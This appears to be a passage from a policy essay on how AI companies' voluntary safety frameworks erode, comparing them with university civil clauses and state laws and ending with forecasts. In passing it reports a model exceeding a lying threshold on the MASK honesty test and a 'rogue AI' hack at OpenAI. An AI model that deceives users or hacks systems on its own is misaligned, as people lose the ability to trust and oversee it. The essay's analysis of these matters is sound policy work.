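METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reports several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models, and METR criticised its small sample and the framing of its questions.

In the second report, from August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed for some time to notice, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Those classifiers are part of the protection that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its rivals do.

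METR's researchers examined Anthropic's misalignment findings in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. That reason will weaken as models improve. The researchers gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

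METR had much better access for its November work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

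METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

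*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, in the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it admitted that a factor above 2 was plausible, though it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public wording was defensible but misled readers about how close the estimate was to 2.

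METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. If that is true, withholding the evidence serves safety as well as Anthropic's business. Without that evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement on the one threshold that Anthropic has declared met.

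Anthropic let METR inspect it, which an institution that had made a purely symbolic promise would be expected to avoid. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would place evaluators inside all the leading companies and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He thinks the industry must slow down, but he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A company would behave this way if it wanted to hold back but not alone. The proposal is also convenient for Anthropic, which has just stopped promising to hold back by itself.

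### Other developers' frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also contained a stopping rule. The company would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

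OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a model, while Anthropic's 2024 exception applied as soon as a rival was on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI's version is harder to abuse because outsiders can see a release and dispute whether the safeguards were comparable, but they cannot easily check a company's expectations about its competitors.

Google DeepMind had made a similar reservation two months before OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. This loosened its commitment, but a third version in September 2025 widened what the framework covered. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models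 that could speed up AI research.

By spring 2025, all three companies had made their safeguards depend partly on their rivals. Anthropic was the first of the three to write a broad exception of this kind, in 2024, so its rivals' clauses cannot explain that step. Those clauses may have made it easier for Anthropic to drop its pause commitment in 2026, because it no longer had a competitor with a firmer promise.

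The reported case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how a developer can keep a threshold and still release a model that exceeds it. In August 2025 xAI required its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise holds to be true. That month it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which reportedly exceeded the limit by a wide margin. The company reasoned that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model to write software and not as a general assistant.

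That may be a sensible view of the risk, although programmers also need to know whether a coding model is telling the truth about its work. The limit was precise and xAI published the result, so the breach was easy to see, but this didn't make the limit binding because xAI chose which models it covered. This is a case of reinterpretation, like the Bremen dispute over the computing course.

### How well companies kept wider commitments

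In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and research into AI's risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's disclosures against detailed criteria based on eight of these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent.

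The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could count only public information, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The scores therefore measure how far outsiders can confirm that a company kept its word, and a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights.

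At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By early 2026 only 12 companies, including Anthropic, had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 per cent.

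Those scores are based on what companies wrote, so a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and still score badly. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its RSP, which is in tension with the Seoul promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic may continue with a model despite a high overall risk if it judges that its own contribution to that risk is small enough. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the RSP among the ways it was meeting its Seoul commitments.

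The same account mentions that Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Like the certification of American chemical companies, it covers management systems and sets no limit on harm. The RSP's yearly outside review is similarly limited, since Anthropic specifies that the reviewer will check whether it followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A company could release a dangerous model and still pass that review if it had published the required reports first.

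## Whether the university record predicts what AI developers will do

### Where the comparison is weak

German universities that refused defence contracts usually gave up very little money, and Kassel's senate did not have to justify its civil clause to shareholders. But an AI developer that holds back its newest model gives up its main product, which its investors have already paid to develop.

Companies also change their rules faster. Kassel's senate changed its clause once in 13 years and needed two votes, almost five months apart, to do it. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its RSP to version 3.4 in about the same five months. How long a university clause lasted is therefore weak evidence of how long a company's policy will last.

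The promises also differ in kind. A civil clause forbids a type of work, and a university can comply with it for decades without doing anything. A frontier safety framework sets conditions for going ahead, and the developer's own progress brings it closer to the point where they apply. A developer may have honest reasons to relax such a condition, as the NIH did when it loosened its rules on recombinant DNA.

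Companies have some advantages over universities in keeping voluntary limits. Management can order a research team to stop, whereas academic freedom restricts a German university senate's power to do the same to a professor. Only a few companies can build leading models, and by Olson's reasoning a group that small may restrain itself without penalties to enforce the limits, which hundreds of universities could not do.

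### Where it holds

Universities and AI developers can usually rewrite their own promises, and they decide for themselves whether they have kept them. Both also have rivals and a state that wants their work. Some AI developers' limits have already eroded in the same ways as universities' limits.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case that closely resembles Bremen's dispute over the word "peaceful". In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics found the wording clear, but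 no independent body could settle the question before the release.

A case at Google is closer to disuse. The company's framework calls for new tests when an update materially improves performance. That same month, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google first pointed to its tests of the older model, then told Gallagher that it had done more testing. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Google may have tested that model thoroughly, but outsiders had no way to tell.

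In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued from the economics of AI that companies would drop these policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic removed its promise to pause 19 months later. The university record wasn't needed to predict that such promises would weaken, but it is more useful for predicting how a rule will weaken and what will trigger the change.

The university record also includes restraint that no law required, such as the Rockefeller team's decision to end its embryo experiments. In 2026, Anthropic similarly limited its Mythos Preview model to selected partners and more than 40 other organisations, for defensive security work. Williams and Freund had noted that Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy no longer mentioned cyber operations. A developer may therefore show more restraint than its written policy requires, as well as less.

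### Scores for four current commitments

The table scores four commitments from 0 to 2 on features from the older cases, and a higher score means a commitment is more likely to survive. A commitment gets 2 points each if several independent parties must agree to a change, if outsiders can routinely see a breach, if rivals have to do the same, and if keeping it currently costs little. The table leaves out whether the work can move elsewhere, because the cost score already counts customers a company would lose to rivals.

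| Feature | Anthropic: no lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards whatever rivals do | OpenAI: no release of a high-risk model without safeguards | Google: "appropriate human oversight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to a change? | 0: Anthropic can offer new terms alone | 0: the board only has to consult the trust | 0: OpenAI decides alone | 0: Google decides alone, as it did in 2025 |
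| Can outsiders see a breach? | 1: a new Pentagon deal would probably become public, but not how the Pentagon used Claude | 1: outside hackers test the classifiers, but Anthropic itself missed a gap for some time | 1: releases are public, but OpenAI rates the risk | 0: "appropriate" has no agreed meaning |
| Must rivals do the same? | 1: OpenAI named similar uses but tied its limits to existing law | 1: some have similar safeguards, but none has to match these | 1: others have similar frameworks, with exceptions | 1: other developers make similar promises |
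| What does it cost now? | 1: defence contracts | 2: little, because Anthropic has already built them | 0: possible delays to a main product | 2: little, because it rules out no obvious contract |
| Total out of 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

On the same scale, CERN's treaty scores 7, losing a point only because CERN cannot monitor all its visitors. Stanford's secrecy rule scores 4, Kassel's old clause scores 3, and the Japanese pledge after 2017 scores 2. Stanford's rule has lasted far longer than Kassel's despite scoring only one point higher, so small differences in the total mean little.

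The individual scores are more informative because they suggest how each commitment might erode. Google gives up almost nothing by keeping its phrase, and nobody can check whether it complies, so it has little reason to delete the phrase and can interpret it loosely instead. OpenAI's rule is burdensome and its releases are visible, so it is more likely to make an exception openly. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards look least likely to erode for now, but that could change if rivals dropped theirs and customers began to leave because Anthropic's classifiers block some of their requests.

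### Laws that enforce a developer's own rules

Universities rarely had an outside authority that could punish them for breaking their own rules. California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, created one for AI developers. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

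The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. It protects safety staff who report dangers and requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Kassel had no comparable rules, so if a professor had broken the civil clause, colleagues could have complained only to the university.

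SB 53's main weakness is that it sets no minimum standard. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this as a way to gather evidence before legislators set rules that may be wrong. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

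Both points have merit, but the evidence may arrive slowly. The act did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026, one of the first by a rogue AI, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the act, called the omission a mistake. The act's definitions are a likely reason, since three of the four kinds of incident developers must report involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe.

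Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

New York has also appointed people to enforce its law. The attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports, and a separate state office will oversee incident reports. That office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), so it may start with less expertise than the companies it supervises. A similar law takes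 effect in Illinois in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office any changes to it within five business days, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. That is still a promise to stop, and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

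### Weakening the text before complying with it

Suppose a developer's framework requires a certain safeguard for any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer finds that its new model could do this, but the safeguard is not ready. It deletes the requirement, publishes the revised framework with a reason for the change, and releases the model the same afternoon.

SB 53 would probably not stop this. After a "material modification", a developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, but the act does not restrict what the justification can be, so a developer could cite pressure from a competitor. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act does not define a material modification, so a developer could try to present a small weakening as a clarification. Kassel's two votes gave its clause more protection against a hasty change.

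In December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the act. Two months later, it removed its promise to pause. That promise was in the RSP, which Anthropic still calls "our voluntary safety policy", so the company did not need to change a text that California could enforce. Gallagher criticises the compliance framework for sorting risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

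One argument for keeping two documents is that a company may set itself more ambitious goals if it can't be fined for missing them. SB 53 still bans any misleading statement a developer makes about managing catastrophic risk. A company could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to have followed its voluntary policy, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

The fines are small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which Gallagher put at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year in spring 2026. At that rate, the company earned $1 million about every 26 minutes. In the earlier model of shared promises, fines this small barely raise L, the loss from breaking a promise. Bad publicity would probably hurt a company more.

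The EU's rules are harder to avoid by rewriting a framework. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that removed the commitments from its framework would still have that duty. The act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million on turnover of $20 billion. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it will fine a developer with a weak framework.

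Outside auditors would not solve the problem if developers kept writing the standards. Gallagher suggests copying American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that companies' auditors apply and a federal regulator supervises the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. A board of technical experts could revise its rules faster than a legislature could, but most of the people it would need now work for AI developers.

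### What investors can enforce

If a company sells shares to the public, investors can also sue it without waiting for an attorney general, and their losses can far exceed $1 million. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, they can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the document that registers the shares, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they must show intent or recklessness.

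This liability may already have led Anthropic to disclose information that its safety policy had not led it to disclose. In its investor filing, the company said it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expected rather than its current ones. It apparently did not announce this separately on its website.

But investors can sue over a misleading description of a policy, not over a weak policy. A company can protect itself by warning that it may change its safety rules at any time. Courts also tend to treat general promises of good conduct as aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected a shareholders' suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, partly because the code did not guarantee that everyone would follow it. A suit over a vague safety promise could fail for the same reason. A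 long pause could also cost investors more than a broken promise would.

### The threat of federal override

State laws on AI may not last. Federal law can override SB 53, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks.

Members of Congress have since drafted compromises. A House draft from June would require large developers to address catastrophic risks but would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes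 a September draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

Unlike Bavaria's ban on civil clauses, these drafts would let companies keep their frameworks, and the Senate draft could hold companies to a stricter standard. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use is closer to the Bavarian ban. SB 53 offers no protection against such a demand, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

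### Proposals to bind rivals together

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain wants an agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency and is giving this priority over its own AI law.

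The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover nearly all the leading developers. In the model of shared promises, such an agreement would raise s, the share of rivals that hold back. Independent checks would also let each developer see whether the others were complying. German universities and the signatories of the Japanese pledge could not easily find this out about their peers.

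Burnham's announcement includes no penalties and no point at which a developer would have to stop. It asks companies to be transparent and offers them help with testing from Britain's AI Security Institute. G20 declarations are not legally binding, and members adopt them by consensus. CERN's founders agreed on a strict rule because they gave up little by signing, while the United States and China would have to limit a technology that both consider vital. A weak compact could do harm if governments used it as a reason to postpone laws.

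Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that a December 2026 bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers could spend on AI that improves itself. The state would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent experts would verify the companies' monthly safety reports.

The bill combines a numerical limit, outside checks and equal treatment of the main rivals, which no German civil clause had. Deciding which computing counts would be difficult. Training a model to write better software helps customers and also speeds up AI research, so inspectors would face the same dual-use problem as a university judging a sensor. Research could also move to a sixth company or to another country, and Congress could void the law.

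### Predictions

These predictions are inferences from six older cases and a few recent ones at AI companies. Some of those cases suggested the patterns in the first place. The percentages are rough judgements.

There is a 75 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 Google will have publicly defended a disputed military use of its AI as consistent with its principles, and that those principles will still include the phrase "appropriate human oversight". Vague wording is easy to keep because it can be reinterpreted, as Bremen's government did with "peaceful" without changing the law. The prediction fails if Google removes the phrase or no such dispute arises.

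If Anthropic announces before 2028 that an existing model meets its threshold for automated research, there is a 60 per cent chance that it will loosen the threshold or the duties attached to it within six months before or after the announcement. A statement that it expects a model to meet the threshold would not count. Developers tend to change promises around the time that keeping them first becomes a burden, as Anthropic did with both its ASL-3 security standard and its earlier research threshold. The main reason for doubt is that crossing the new threshold has milder consequences.

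There is an 80 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 at least one large developer will have weakened the framework it published under SB 53 without being penalised for the change itself. Weakening means raising a threshold, removing a safeguard or adding an exception. Any developer can make such a change on its own, and the act requires only an explanation. The forecast would be wrong if a developer were penalised for weakening its framework, or if every developer kept or strengthened its text for two years.

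If California or New York penalises a developer under these laws before 2029, there is a 75 per cent chance that the first case will concern a missing document, a late report or a false statement. Officials can check paperwork more easily than safeguards, and Stanford's staff can apply the university's secrecy rule for the same reason. A first penalty for failing to apply a promised safeguard would count against this prediction.

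No leading developer will stop training its most capable model, or withhold it from all customers, for three months before the end of 2027 solely because of its own framework (90 per cent confidence). A limited release like that of Mythos Preview would not count. Developers now have more to lose from such a pause, and the largest have already written exceptions into their frameworks that depend on what rivals do. One publicly announced pause of that length, attributed to the framework, would refute this prediction.

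If Anthropic drops or narrows either of its two military limits before 2029, there is a 70 per cent chance that it will start with the limit on autonomous weapons rather than the one on mass surveillance. More reliable models could remove the company's main objection to such weapons, but not its objection to mass surveillance. The prediction fails if the company loosens both limits at once.

Any Manchester Compact that G20 leaders adopt by the end of 2027 will very probably (90 per cent) contain neither penalties for developers nor a duty to stop under stated conditions. Governments have accepted strict limits most readily when they had little to lose, and here they have a great deal to lose.
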